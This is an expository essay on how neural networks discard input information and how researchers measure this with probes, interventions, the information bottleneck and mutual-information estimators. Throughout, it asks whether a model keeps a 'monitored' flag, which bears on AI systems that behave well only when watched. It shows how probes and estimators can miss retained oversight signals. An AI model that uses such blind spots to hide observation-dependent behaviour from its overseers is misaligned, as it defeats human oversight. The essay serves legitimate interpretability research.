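# What a neural network discards from its input, and whether that reveals its goals

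## Four meanings of discarding information

A neural network is a mathematical function with many weights, which training adjusts using examples. It turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to its weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear rule to the result, and passes the new list to the next layer. The list a layer computes for a given input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. By convention, X is the input and Z is the representation.

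A neural network usually discards some of its input. For example, a network that answers "yes" or "no" to a question about a photograph outputs a single word, which can't hold most of the information in the photograph. If a network discards a fact about its input, does that show that the fact doesn't matter to the network's goals? The question is especially important in practice for signs that someone is monitoring or testing an AI system, because a system that had truly lost all such signs could not behave well only when observed. But "discarding" has at least four meanings, and researchers use different methods to detect them.

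### Entropy and mutual information

One small example can illustrate all four meanings. The input consists of three bits: the shape of an object (S), its colour (C), and a flag (M) that is 1 when the situation is "monitored" and 0 when it is not. Each bit is an independent fair coin flip. The network's task is to name the shape. In real systems, signs of oversight are scattered through the input instead of appearing as a single flag, but three bits are few enough to calculate every quantity by hand.

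Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. Natural logarithms give nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy. A flag that was on nine times out of ten would have only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "on" would usually be right. The whole input has eight equally likely values, so H(X) = 3 bits.

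Mutual information measures how much knowing a second variable reduces that uncertainty: I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), where H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. Suppose the first layer copies only shape and colour, so that Z = (S, C). Anyone who sees Z still has to guess the flag, so H(X|Z) = 1 bit and I(X;Z) = 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Z contains no information about the flag, so I(M;Z) = 0. These figures describe what a representation contains, but they do not directly establish which parts of it cause the network's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, notes this limit for information theory in general.

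### What later layers cannot regain

If a second layer receives only the first layer's representation, the data-processing inequality applies: I(X;Z₂) ≤ I(X;Z₁). Processing can rearrange or lose information, but cannot add any. If the first layer keeps (S, C) and the second keeps S, the count falls from 3 to 2 to 1. The last representation is still sufficient, because it keeps all the input's information about the shape. The inequality also holds for any single fact, so once I(M;Z₁) = 0, no later layer can recover the flag, whatever its size.

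In a single-stream network, where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, information about the input can only fall or hold steady from layer to layer. Many networks, however, have connections that skip layers. Lee and Bajić (2021), in *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets*, studied a 23-layer network of a type common in medical imaging, in which four skip connections carry the output of early layers forward to late ones. The estimated information fell towards the middle of the network and then, early in training, rose again at layers 11, 14, 17 and 20, where the skipped data merge back in. The rise came from information that the skip connections had carried past the middle layers, not from late layers recovering what the middle ones had discarded.

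Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, carry earlier states forward at every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a running vector, the residual stream, which is the sum of a word's original encoding and the outputs of all layers so far. Information in it persists unless a layer deletes it, and the paper reports hints that certain components do this by writing the negative of what they read. So the flag may remain in the sum even when a layer's own output contains no trace of it. Attention also moves information from one word's stream to another's, so the state at one word may lack the flag while the state at its neighbour holds it. The inequality does hold for all the streams taken together, because each layer computes the next full set of streams from the previous set.

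Signals taken together can carry information about a message even when none of them does so alone. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2019) defines information flow so that if at some moment no connection in a system carries information about a message, the message cannot reappear later. The paper calls this the Broken Telephone property. The property can fail if a connection counts as carrying information only when its own mutual information with the message is above zero. Suppose one node holds the message bit M and another generates a random bit R. The first sends M XOR R, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they agree, and the second sends R. Each signal on its own is a fair coin flip and carries 0 bits about M, but a receiver that combines them recovers M exactly. A researcher who tested the connections one by one would conclude that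 the message was gone just before the receiver recovered it. The paper's definition therefore counts a signal as carrying information if the signal and the message depend on each other *given some subset of the other signals*.

### Destroyed, unreadable, locally flat, unused

A fact M is *destroyed* at a layer when no decoder (a procedure for guessing the fact from the layer's representation Z) can do better than it would without the representation. This means that the mutual information I(M;Z) is 0. The layer that keeps only shape and colour destroys the flag, so every decoder will guess it right half the time. Researchers can test for destruction directly by estimating mutual information or by training a second network to reconstruct the input from Z. A successful reconstruction proves that the information survived, but a failed one may only mean that the decoder was weak.

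Strict destruction may be the wrong thing to look for in language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that two different prompts lead to different representations at the last word with probability 1, provided the weights come from a continuous distribution. A decoder with unlimited precision could then recover any fact in the prompt. However, the theorem gives no lower bound on the size of the differences.

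A fact is *unreadable* when no decoder in a stated class can recover it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted, encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone without it. The paper therefore fixes a class of predictors and defines usable information as the lowest average loss that any predictor in the class achieves without the representation, minus the lowest that any achieves with it. If the class contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

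Now let the layer compute Z = (S, C, S XOR M). The first and third numbers together determine the flag, so I(M;Z) = 1 bit. Suppose the class of decoders is all logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the numbers in Z into a probability. The best of them assigns 50% to "monitored" on every input, as it would without Z, so the usable information is 0. (A linear rule that makes hard yes-or-no guesses can get three of the four relevant combinations right, so the result also depends on how predictions are scored.) A decoder with one hidden layer can compute the XOR and recover the whole bit. The network's own next layers could do the same, which is why usable information, unlike mutual information, can increase with processing.

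Researchers test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a representation. The result depends on the type of probe, since restricting the predictor may conceal information that is present but hard to extract, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out. It also depends on which numbers the probe receives. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models images of several objects and asked whether one particular object was there. They then trained linear probes to predict how many *other* objects the image contained, which the models had not been asked. In one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the average error was 0.60 objects for a probe on the best internal layer and 1.78 for a probe on the two final scores for "yes" and "no", against a baseline of 2.00. The count seems almost entirely lost from those two scores, but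 a probe on several hundred of the highest final scores had an average error of 0.84.

Some instruments measure how the layer responds to changes in its input, rather than what a decoder could recover from the layer. A fact is *locally flat* when small changes to it have little effect on the representation. To allow small changes, let the flag be a number m that can vary between 0 and 1. Suppose the layer passes shape and colour through unchanged and replaces m with 1/(1 + e^(−20(m − ½))), which is close to an on-off switch. Moving m from 0 to 0.01 changes the layer's output by about 0.00001, while moving it from 0 to 1 changes the output by 0.9999. A researcher who tried only small changes near 0 or 1 would find almost no response to the flag, even though the layer preserves it in full.

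Local flatness is measured with the Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the representation changes with each number in the input. *Learning to Compress* (Patel and Shwartz Ziv, 2024) defines the local rank of a layer as the average rank of this table over the data. The rank at an input is the number of independent directions of small change that get through the layer, and small changes in the remaining directions are lost near that input. A direction's strength (its singular value) is hardly ever exactly zero, so in practice the paper counts only directions whose strength exceeds a threshold. In the example the strengths are 1, 1 and about 0.0009. With a threshold of 0.01 the local rank is 2 and the layer appears to have dropped the flag, but with a threshold of 0.0001 the local rank is 3 and nothing is missing.

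Finally, a fact is *unused* when changing it, with all else fixed, leaves the output the same. Suppose the layer copies all three bits and the final layer reads only the first. The layer still contains the flag, a trivial decoder can recover it, and the layer responds to it at full strength. But flipping the flag doesn't change the output for any of the four combinations of shape and colour.

Only intervention tests whether the network uses a piece of information. A researcher can change the flag in the input or intervene inside the network. In ablation, the researcher removes a component and checks whether a behaviour disappears. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output shifts towards that of the first run. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang,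 2025) applies patching to an image model that counts objects, and reports that some information a probe can decode has little effect on the output, while some parts of the internal state affect the output even though a probe decodes little from them.

An intervention only shows whether a network uses a piece of information on the inputs tested. Suppose a network outputs the shape bit when the flag is on and the colour bit when it is off. When the two bits are equal, which is half the time, flipping the flag doesn't change the output. If the test set contained only such inputs, the flag would appear unused, even though it determines which bit the network outputs.

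A destroyed fact is also unreadable, since a restricted decoder cannot recover what no decoder can. Otherwise, none of the four can be inferred from another without further assumptions, such as about the decoder, the size of the changes, or how the facts in the input depend on one another. Because of that dependence, *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measures both how far a pixel can vary while a layer's output barely changes and how uncertain a decoder's reconstruction of that pixel remains. The two measures can disagree because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a decoder may fill in a pixel that played no part in computing the layer. This cannot happen in the example, because its three bits are independent. If the flag instead matched the colour bit nine times out of ten, a layer that copied only shape and colour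 would still carry 0.53 bits about the flag, and a decoder that reported the colour bit would be right about monitoring 90% of the time.

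## Minimal sufficient representations

A network that only has to name an object's shape could discard the colour and the monitoring flag without making more mistakes. In statistics, a representation Z of an input X is *sufficient* for a target Y when I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), meaning that Z carries as much information about the target as the whole input does. A sufficient representation is *minimal* when no other sufficient representation has a lower I(X;Z), the amount of information it carries about the input.

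With the three-bit input and shape as the target, I(X;Y) is 1 bit. Copying all three bits is sufficient and gives I(X;Z) = 3 bits. Copying shape alone is also sufficient, but gives I(X;Z) = 1 bit. This is minimal because every sufficient representation has I(Z;Y) = 1 bit, and I(X;Z) is never smaller than I(Z;Y).

Minimal sufficient representations appeal to anyone who hopes to infer a network's goals from the information it discards. If training reliably produced them, a researcher could learn what the network's task required by checking what its layers had kept. This works only if the target is clear and training discards everything the target doesn't require.

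### From coin flips to the information bottleneck

In classical statistics, a sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps all the information the data contain about an unknown parameter. Someone estimating the bias of a coin from 100 flips can write down the number of heads and throw away the order, because the order gives no further information about the bias. The full list of flips is sufficient too, but it isn't minimal. Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019), in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, trace minimal sufficiency to papers from 1950 and 1951 and explain that any irreversible processing of a minimal sufficient statistic loses information about the target. For example, rounding the number of heads to the nearest ten would lose information about the coin's bias.

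Coin flips are an unusually easy case. Outside a family of well-behaved distributions, the size of a sufficient statistic grows with the amount of data, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) note in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed a looser version. It allows the map from input to representation to be random, and it allows the representation to lose some information about the target if this saves enough elsewhere. The method minimises

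I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

where β, a number from zero upwards, sets the value of information about the target. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, describe β as an exchange rate: the method gives up 1/β bits about the target to save one bit elsewhere. At β = 0 the best representation sends every input to the same point.

Here are the scores for the three-bit input with shape as the target. Lower is better.

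| Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Score | At β = 0.5 | At β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3 | 1 | 3 − β | 2.5 | 1 |
| Shape and colour | 2 | 1 | 2 − β | 1.5 | 0 |
| Shape | 1 | 1 | 1 − β | 0.5 | −1 |
| The flag | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only the shape beats keeping everything by 2 bits for any β. It beats keeping nothing when β is above 1, because its score, 1 − β, is then below 0. No other representation can do better when β is above 1. Since I(X;Z) is at least I(Z;Y), any score is at least (1 − β) I(Z;Y). The shape carries only 1 bit, so I(Z;Y) is at most 1 and the score can't fall below 1 − β.

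### When the input fully determines the target

In this example the same solution is optimal for every β above 1. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that this happens whenever the input fully determines the target. Suppose we plot the most information a representation can have about the target against the information it has about the input. For the three-bit input, the curve rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), then stays flat until (3, 1). The optimum is the corner at (1, 1) for every β above 1 and the origin for every β below 1. When β is exactly 1, all points on the sloping line are equally good.

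When the target is noisy, the curve bends gradually. Suppose the label is the shape, but wrong 10% of the time. An exact copy of the shape carries 1 bit about the input and 0.53 bits about the label, while a copy that is wrong 5% of the time carries 0.71 bits about the input and 0.42 about the label. At β = 2 the exact copy scores −0.06 and the inexact copy scores −0.12, which is better because the bottleneck objective is minimized. The best error rate for the copy depends on β.

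Many classification problems are deterministic. Most real datasets contain each input at most once, so within the data the input determines the label. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that varying β then no longer produces a graded series of representations. They trained networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with an estimate of I(X;Z) added to the loss, and found only three kinds of solution. One kept about 8 nats of information about the image, one kept little beyond the identity of the digit, and one kept nothing. Squaring the I(X;Z) term in the objective recovers the solutions in between.

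However, a representation at one of those points can be optimal by the bottleneck's standard without containing any meaningful summary of the input. A representation that equals the label with probability α, and is otherwise blank, lies on the same straight line and scores just as well as one that saves information by merging similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. The groupings that the networks learned also look arbitrary. In one MNIST run, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared a third, while other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently.

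The result also limits how layers can differ. If a classifier makes no errors on its data, every layer must carry full information about the label, so layers can differ only in how much other information they carry. Later layers therefore cannot trade prediction for compression in the way an earlier theory proposed. The minimal sufficient corner still exists and is easier to find, since any β above 1 reaches it.

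### Minimal for which target, and which loss?

Which representation is minimal depends on the choice of the target Y. Tishby and colleagues give the example of recorded speech, where the target might be the words or the speaker's identity. A representation that is minimal for one could be useless for the other.

A less obvious problem appears in the earlier case where the flag decides whether the network outputs the shape or the colour. The answer is a single bit that the input fully determines, so the minimal sufficient representation is just the answer. It carries 0 bits about the flag, because the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever value the flag has. A last layer that held only the answer would have discarded all information about the flag, even though the network needed the flag to compute the answer.

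Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call a variable a nuisance if it is independent of the target Y. They prove that a sufficient representation Z of the input X has at most I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) bits of information about any nuisance. This bound is 0 for a minimal sufficient representation when the input determines the target. The flag in this example is a nuisance because on its own it gives no information about the answer, but a nuisance can still determine what the network does.

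The loss, the formula that scores a network's predictions, matters as well. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, calls a representation Bayes-sufficient if some prediction rule that reads only the representation can achieve the lowest possible expected loss. Different losses then require different information:

- Zero-one loss, which counts mistakes, requires only the most probable class.
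- Squared loss requires the average value of the target given the input.
- Log loss, which penalises a low probability on the correct answer, requires the probability of every possible answer.

For example, suppose one input leads to 0 or 10 with equal probability and another always leads to 5. A representation can merge the two inputs under squared loss, since their outcomes both average 5, but not under log loss.

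Now suppose the label matches the shape 95% of the time when the flag is off and 55% of the time when it is on. The best single guess is always the shape, so under zero-one loss the representation can discard the flag and accuracy stays at 75%. But discarding it reduces the information about the label from 0.36 bits to 0.19, so under log loss the minimal representation includes the flag. The definition I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y) gives the same result as log loss here, because it also requires the representation to preserve the full label probabilities.

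Sevetlidis tested this with a label whose more likely value depended only on a variable S, but whose exact probability depended on both S and a five-valued variable T. In networks that had a narrow layer and were trained only to predict the more likely value, a probe recovered S perfectly but T only 20% of the time, which is chance. With a wider layer, the figure for T rose to 31%, although the task didn't require T. Training a wide network to predict the probabilities raised the figure to 48%.

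### What must a language model's representation be sufficient for?

A language model's basic training uses log loss on the next token, which is a word or part of a word. On the narrowest reading, the target at each position is the next token, and the minimal representation contains only the probability of each possible next token. On a wider reading, the target is all the text that could follow. Shalizi and Crutchfield describe the minimal sufficient representation for that target, which merges two histories if and only if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Researchers now call a representation that is sufficient for the whole future a *belief state*.

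Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer* that good next-token prediction does not guarantee a belief state. For example, suppose a text contains the flag, then a comma, then the flag again. Just before the comma, a model only has to predict a comma, so the vector it predicts from need not contain the flag. When the flag is due again, attention can look it up at its original position. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that, because attention can look back, transformers have no inherent pressure to compress the history. They add a second loss that trains the model's final state at each position to predict the final state at the next position, and prove that a model that meets both objectives perfectly has belief states.

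It seems that real models often carry more information than predicting the next token requires, but the claim that they *must* is too strong given the theorem of Hu and colleagues. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) takes earlier work to show that transformers minimising next-token loss must represent probabilities over the entire future. That earlier work, *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), found belief states in small transformers trained on artificial data.

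The best evidence comes from *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave six open language models long strings of letters generated by 40 random processes with hidden states. The best predictor of such a process tracks the probability of each hidden state, and in 30 of the 40 processes those probabilities contain more information than the next-letter probabilities. Linear probes recovered the hidden-state probabilities from the models' activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Replacing the recovered probabilities with unrelated ones made the models' predictions much worse, so the models were using them.

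For a general-purpose assistant, the future includes whatever a user might ask. If a user may ask for any of the three bits, a representation formed before the question arrives must keep all three to be sufficient, so the minimal sufficient representation is the whole input. Likewise, if a user could ask the model to repeat its prompt word for word, a sufficient representation must preserve every word of the prompt. This information can be spread across several vectors.

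How often a question comes up affects the bottleneck but not exact sufficiency. Suppose 99% of questions are about the shape and 1% are about the flag. Keeping the flag adds 1 bit to I(X;Z) but only 0.01 bits of useful information on average, so the bottleneck keeps it only when β is above 100. Whether a compressed model would lose signs of oversight therefore depends on how often those signs helped it during training and how strong the pressure to compress was. Training on rewards also changes which information counts as useful.

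### Are minimal representations desirable?

The usual argument for minimality is that it prevents a classifier from learning accidental correlations in the training data. If the photographs of cats in a training set happen to be darker than the others, a classifier using a representation that has discarded brightness cannot learn to associate darkness with cats. Achille and Soatto add that minimality also simplifies the classifier's task.

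In *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) doubt that low I(X;Z) is the right aim. Existing guarantees linking it to performance on new data are too loose to be useful, and invertible networks perform well even though they discard no information. A simple classifier may also be unable to read a minimal representation. They propose defining minimality by usable information: decoders from a chosen class should be able to predict the label but not to tell apart two examples with the same label. Across 562 networks, this kind of minimality correlated strongly with performance on new data.

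That is a good argument for minimality only if the task will not change, because later training cannot learn colour from a layer that keeps only shape.

### Should ordinary training produce them?

Even if minimal representations were always desirable, training might not produce them. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is log loss averaged over the training examples. It contains no I(X;Z) term, so a network can reach the same lowest loss whether it keeps everything, shape and colour, or shape alone. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about networks trained to reconstruct their input, which can simply copy it unless the objective includes some measure of complexity. When Kolchinsky and colleagues trained their MNIST networks without the compression term, the hidden layer retained information irrelevant to the digit.

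So any pressure to compress must come from something other than the loss. Achille and Soatto offer the most developed argument that such pressure exists. They argue that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, limits how much information the weights hold about the training set because it adjusts them using small random batches of examples. They also prove that the amount of information in the weights bounds how much irrelevant information the representations hold. Compression would then be a by-product of the training method. The strength of this effect in a given network has to be measured.

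The architecture may also contribute. Achille and Soatto show that if a layer is noisy or narrow enough to lose information, and the next layer is still sufficient, there is a tighter limit on how much information about nuisances the next layer can hold. Noise matters more than narrowness here, since one number of unlimited precision could encode an entire image. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) also attributes compression mainly to the architecture, and cites a rival view that compression appears only with explicit regularisation, such as random noise or a penalty on large weights.

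A penalty on large weights favours a kind of simplicity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, for increasingly complex tasks, a suitably chosen penalty leads to nearly the shortest possible description of the training data. But a function with a short description can still produce a representation that contains a lot of information about the input. For example, a very short program can copy the input in full.

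According to the injectivity theorem, different prompts almost always lead to different representations in a language model. When they do, I(X;Z) equals H(X) for a finite set of prompts, which is the highest value it can have. Such a representation is strictly minimal only if the target requires the entire prompt. Claims that language models compress must therefore rely on a looser measure, such as how much information survives added noise or how much a limited decoder can extract. This applies to *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which estimates that models from six families finish training close to the limit of optimal compression.

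On balance, the theory gives reason to expect some compression but no reason to expect a minimal representation, particularly in large networks with spare capacity. Sevetlidis trained image networks to name only the family of a plant or animal. A linear probe on a 512-number layer could still name the exact species, out of 277, 43% of the time. Narrowing the layer to 64 numbers reduced the probe's accuracy only to 32%.

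## Estimating mutual information inside a network

Researchers need to measure I(X;Z) to find out whether training brings a representation close to the minimum. For most networks, the exact value is known from theory, but it doesn't help because it is infinite for continuous inputs and usually the same before and after training for inputs from a finite dataset. Getting an informative finite value requires noise or rounding, either inside the network or in the measurement.

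### Why the exact value is uninformative

Suppose the input x is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and a layer has a single unit that computes z = tanh(w(x − 0.5)), where the weight w is positive. The tanh function always increases, following an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Different inputs therefore give different outputs, so anyone who knows z exactly can calculate x exactly. Each decimal place of x takes about 3.3 bits to state, and x has infinitely many decimal places. Since z determines all of them, the mutual information I(x;z) is infinite.

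*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) reaches the same result from the formula I(X;Z) = h(Z) − h(Z|X), where h is differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables. A value spread evenly over an interval of width δ has a differential entropy of log₂ δ, which falls to minus infinity as δ shrinks to zero. Once x is known, z is a single point, so h(Z|X) is minus infinity and I(X;Z) is infinite.

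Goldfeld and Polyanskiy cite a theorem that extends this to whole networks. If at least part of the input's distribution has a continuous density, and the activation function (the nonlinear rule each unit applies) is smooth and strictly increasing, then I(X;Z) is infinite at every layer for almost all weights, even if the layers get narrower. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it can give different inputs the same output. But I(X;Z) is also infinite for a ReLU layer that gives a different output for every input in some continuous range.

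Researchers can avoid infinite mutual information by treating a dataset of n distinct inputs as the whole population, so that each input has probability 1/n and H(X) = log n. With strictly increasing activation functions, different inputs almost always have different representations, so I(X;Z) is also log n. For 4,096 inputs, that is 12 bits, or 8.3 nats, at every layer of a trained or untrained network. I(Z;Y) likewise equals I(X;Y) at every layer.

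### Binning

The simplest way to get an informative figure is to divide each unit's range into m equal bins and record only which bin each output falls into. A layer of d units then has m^d possible combinations of bins. The researcher runs every input through the network, counts how many produce each combination, and calculates the entropy of those frequencies. In a deterministic network, this entropy equals the mutual information between the input and the binned representation.

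Here are the results for the tanh unit, with bins covering −1 to 1:

| Weight w | Range of z | Ten bins | 1,000 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 | 1.0 bit | 5.6 bits |
| 3 | −0.91 to 0.91 | 3.3 bits | 9.6 bits |
| 100 | −1 to 1 | 1.2 bits | 1.9 bits |

At w = 0.1, every output falls into the middle two of the ten bins. At w = 3, the outputs use all ten bins fairly evenly, and the estimate is close to its maximum of 3.32 bits. At w = 100, the curve is almost a step, and 98% of inputs land in the two outermost bins. If training raised w from 0.1 to 100, the estimate would rise and then fall, even though z determines x exactly throughout.

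That last claim assumes exact arithmetic. With 64-bit numbers, tanh rounds to exactly 1 or −1 when its argument is more than about 19 from zero, which happens for 62% of inputs at w = 100. So in practice the unit loses some information, but it still transmits far more than 1.2 bits.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that binning measures clustering. The entropy of the binned outputs falls as a layer's outputs concentrate in fewer bins. Measuring clustering is useful, but it doesn't give the mutual information of the unbinned network.

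Binning works poorly for wide layers, even as a measure of clustering. With 30 bins per unit, a layer of three units has 27,000 cells and a layer of ten has about 590 trillion. A few thousand inputs will rarely share a cell in the wider layer unless they cluster very tightly, so the estimate stays near its maximum. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per unit on a network that classified images of handwritten digits, but one layer had 128 units and therefore 2¹²⁸ cells. The estimate stayed near 9.21 nats, the maximum for 10,000 images, throughout training.

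The range of the bins is also hard to choose, because ReLU outputs have no upper limit, whereas tanh outputs stay between −1 and 1. Chelombiev and colleagues found that the largest activation could differ a hundredfold between layers and stages of training, so with a single range, all of a layer's values may fall into the lowest bin. They reset the boundaries for each layer and stage so that every bin contains the same number of distinct observed values. This makes layers of different scales easier to compare, but the resolution changes during training. With ten such bins, the estimate for the tanh unit would be 3.3 bits at every weight, because each bin would always contain a tenth of the inputs.

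Binned estimates can also violate the data-processing inequality. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, used 30 bins on a ReLU network and found that the estimated information about the label sometimes rose from one layer to the next. For example, suppose the tanh unit with w = 0.1 feeds its output z to a second unit that computes tanh(30z). Together they behave almost exactly like one unit with w = 3, so the ten-bin estimate rises from 1 bit after the first unit to 3.3 bits after the second. The second unit amplifies differences that were too small for the bins to separate.

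### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour estimators replace bins with the distance from each sample to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number. Short distances mean the samples are crowded together and the differential entropy is low. The entropy estimate is the average logarithm of these distances, multiplied by the number of dimensions, plus a term that depends on k, the number of dimensions and the number of samples. Estimating the entropies of X, Z and the pair this way gives the mutual information, I(X;Z) = h(X) + h(Z) − h(X,Z).

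The method assumes that the samples have a density that is roughly constant within each small neighbourhood. In a deterministic network, the pair (X,Z) has no density. For the tanh unit, all the pairs lie on a curve, which has no area. Doubling the number of samples halves the distances along the curve and adds about 1 bit to the estimate, so the estimate never converges. Even when a density exists, the standard estimator can need exponentially many samples. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) attributes this result to earlier work.

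Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, try to reduce the number of dimensions before estimating mutual information. They add noise to the network so that the mutual information is finite, and train an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. They then apply a standard estimator to the compressed data. The method relies on the original data lying close to a low-dimensional surface.

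They also prove that, however much information one variable has about another, compressing it with the linear autoencoder that has the smallest squared error can destroy all of that information. For example, suppose a layer holds two independent numbers, the brightness of an image, which varies from 0 to 255, and a monitoring flag, which is 0 or 1. The best linear compression to one number keeps the brightness and drops the flag. The estimated information about monitoring would then be zero, even though the layer contained the flag.

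### Adding noise to the network

Goldfeld and colleagues made the mutual information finite by building noise into the network. Every hidden unit adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to its output, both during and after training. If two inputs produce outputs that differ by much less than β, later layers can hardly distinguish them. The network therefore does lose information, and the data-processing inequality holds.

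Because the researchers know the exact distribution of the noise, they can estimate I(X;Z) as follows:

1. Run many inputs through the network and record the layer's outputs before it adds its own noise.
2. Centre a bell curve with standard deviation β on each recorded output, average the curves, and calculate the differential entropy of the result. This estimates h(Z).
3. Run one input repeatedly, with fresh noise in the earlier layers each time, and calculate the entropy in the same way. Repeat this for the other inputs and average the results to estimate h(Z|X).
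4. Subtract the second estimate from the first.

A little noise barely affects accuracy. The digit classifiers made 50 errors on average without noise, 51 with β = 0.1, 86 with β = 0.2 and 2,200 with β = 0.5. The slightly noisy networks also learned representations similar to those of the noiseless ones, so they are reasonable substitutes. But the mutual information depends on β. It is 5.3 bits for the tanh unit at w = 3 when β is 0.01, and 8.6 bits when β is 0.001.

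The method also requires many samples, because its worst-case error grows exponentially with the number of units in the layer. For a network whose widest hidden layer had ten units, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.8 nats would have required 4 billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million, after checking that adding more didn't change the results. For a layer with thousands of units, no feasible number of samples would give a useful guarantee.

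Other researchers add noise only when they measure, and leave the network unchanged. As with bins, the scale of the noise matters. Chelombiev and colleagues point out that the same noise blurs a layer with small activations more than one with large activations, so they scale the noise to each layer's largest activation.

### Exact calculation in quantised networks

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimation by training networks that round every activation to one of 256 values (8 bits) before passing it on. Each layer then has a finite number of states, so running the whole dataset through the network and counting how often each state occurs gives I(X;Z) exactly for that dataset.

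The calculation is the same as for binning, but here the rounding happens inside the network, so later layers don't receive the information it removes. The 256 values also cover the range of activations the layer produces. For the tanh unit at w = 0.1, that range would be −0.05 to 0.05, and rounding would preserve about 8 bits, compared with 1 bit for ten fixed bins.

The exact value is often uninformative, however, because wide networks lose almost no information even at 8-bit precision. To see the information change on images of digits, Lorenzen and colleagues had to use hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units, which limited accuracy to about 90%. Less constrained networks were more than 95% accurate, but the information stayed at its maximum in every layer except the last. In a separate test on artificial data, rounding to 4 bits showed more differences between layers, but the network fitted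 the data less well. Lorenzen and colleagues call the information bottleneck, computed exactly, "a limited tool for analysing deep learning".

### Variational bounds

Variational methods train a second network, called a critic, to tell real pairs of x and z from shuffled pairs, in which z comes from a different input. If the critic gives each pair a score f(x,z), then

I(X;Z) ≥ (average of f over real pairs) − ln(average of e^f over shuffled pairs)

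Training adjusts the critic f to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The inequality holds for any bounded f, so a weak critic gives a bound that is too low but still valid. This is guaranteed only for the exact averages, which researchers have to estimate from samples.

The second average is hard to estimate because a few rare pairs can dominate it. Suppose the critic gives a score of 20 to one shuffled pair in a million and 0 to the rest. The true average of e^f is about 486, and its logarithm is 6.2. But a sample of 1,000 shuffled pairs will almost certainly miss the rare pair and give a logarithm of 0, so the supposed lower bound will be 6.2 nats too high.

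McAllester and Stratos tested several of these methods on artificial data with known mutual information, using 128 samples at each training step. When the true value was 18.4 nats, a popular method called MINE gave 9.4 and a contrastive method called CPC gave 4.8. When the true value was 106.3, MINE gave 34.6 and CPC gave 4.85. CPC could not go higher because a contrastive bound can't exceed the logarithm of the number of samples it compares, and ln 128 is 4.85. The researchers tuned each method's settings to get as close as possible to the true value, so these are best-case results.

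### The logarithmic limit

McAllester and Stratos also prove that no method can guarantee a large lower bound without assumptions about the data. If a method's estimate is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 99% for every possible distribution, then its estimate from N samples, where N is at least 50, will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%.

The reason is a version of the birthday problem. If a source has somewhat more than N² equally likely values, N samples from it will probably contain no repeats, so they will look like samples from a source with infinitely many values. The entropy of the first source is only a little above 2 ln N, so a procedure that has to be right about both sources can't safely return much more than that. The same limit applies to mutual information, because mutual information between discrete variables never exceeds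 the entropy of either one, and the continuous case reduces to the discrete one.

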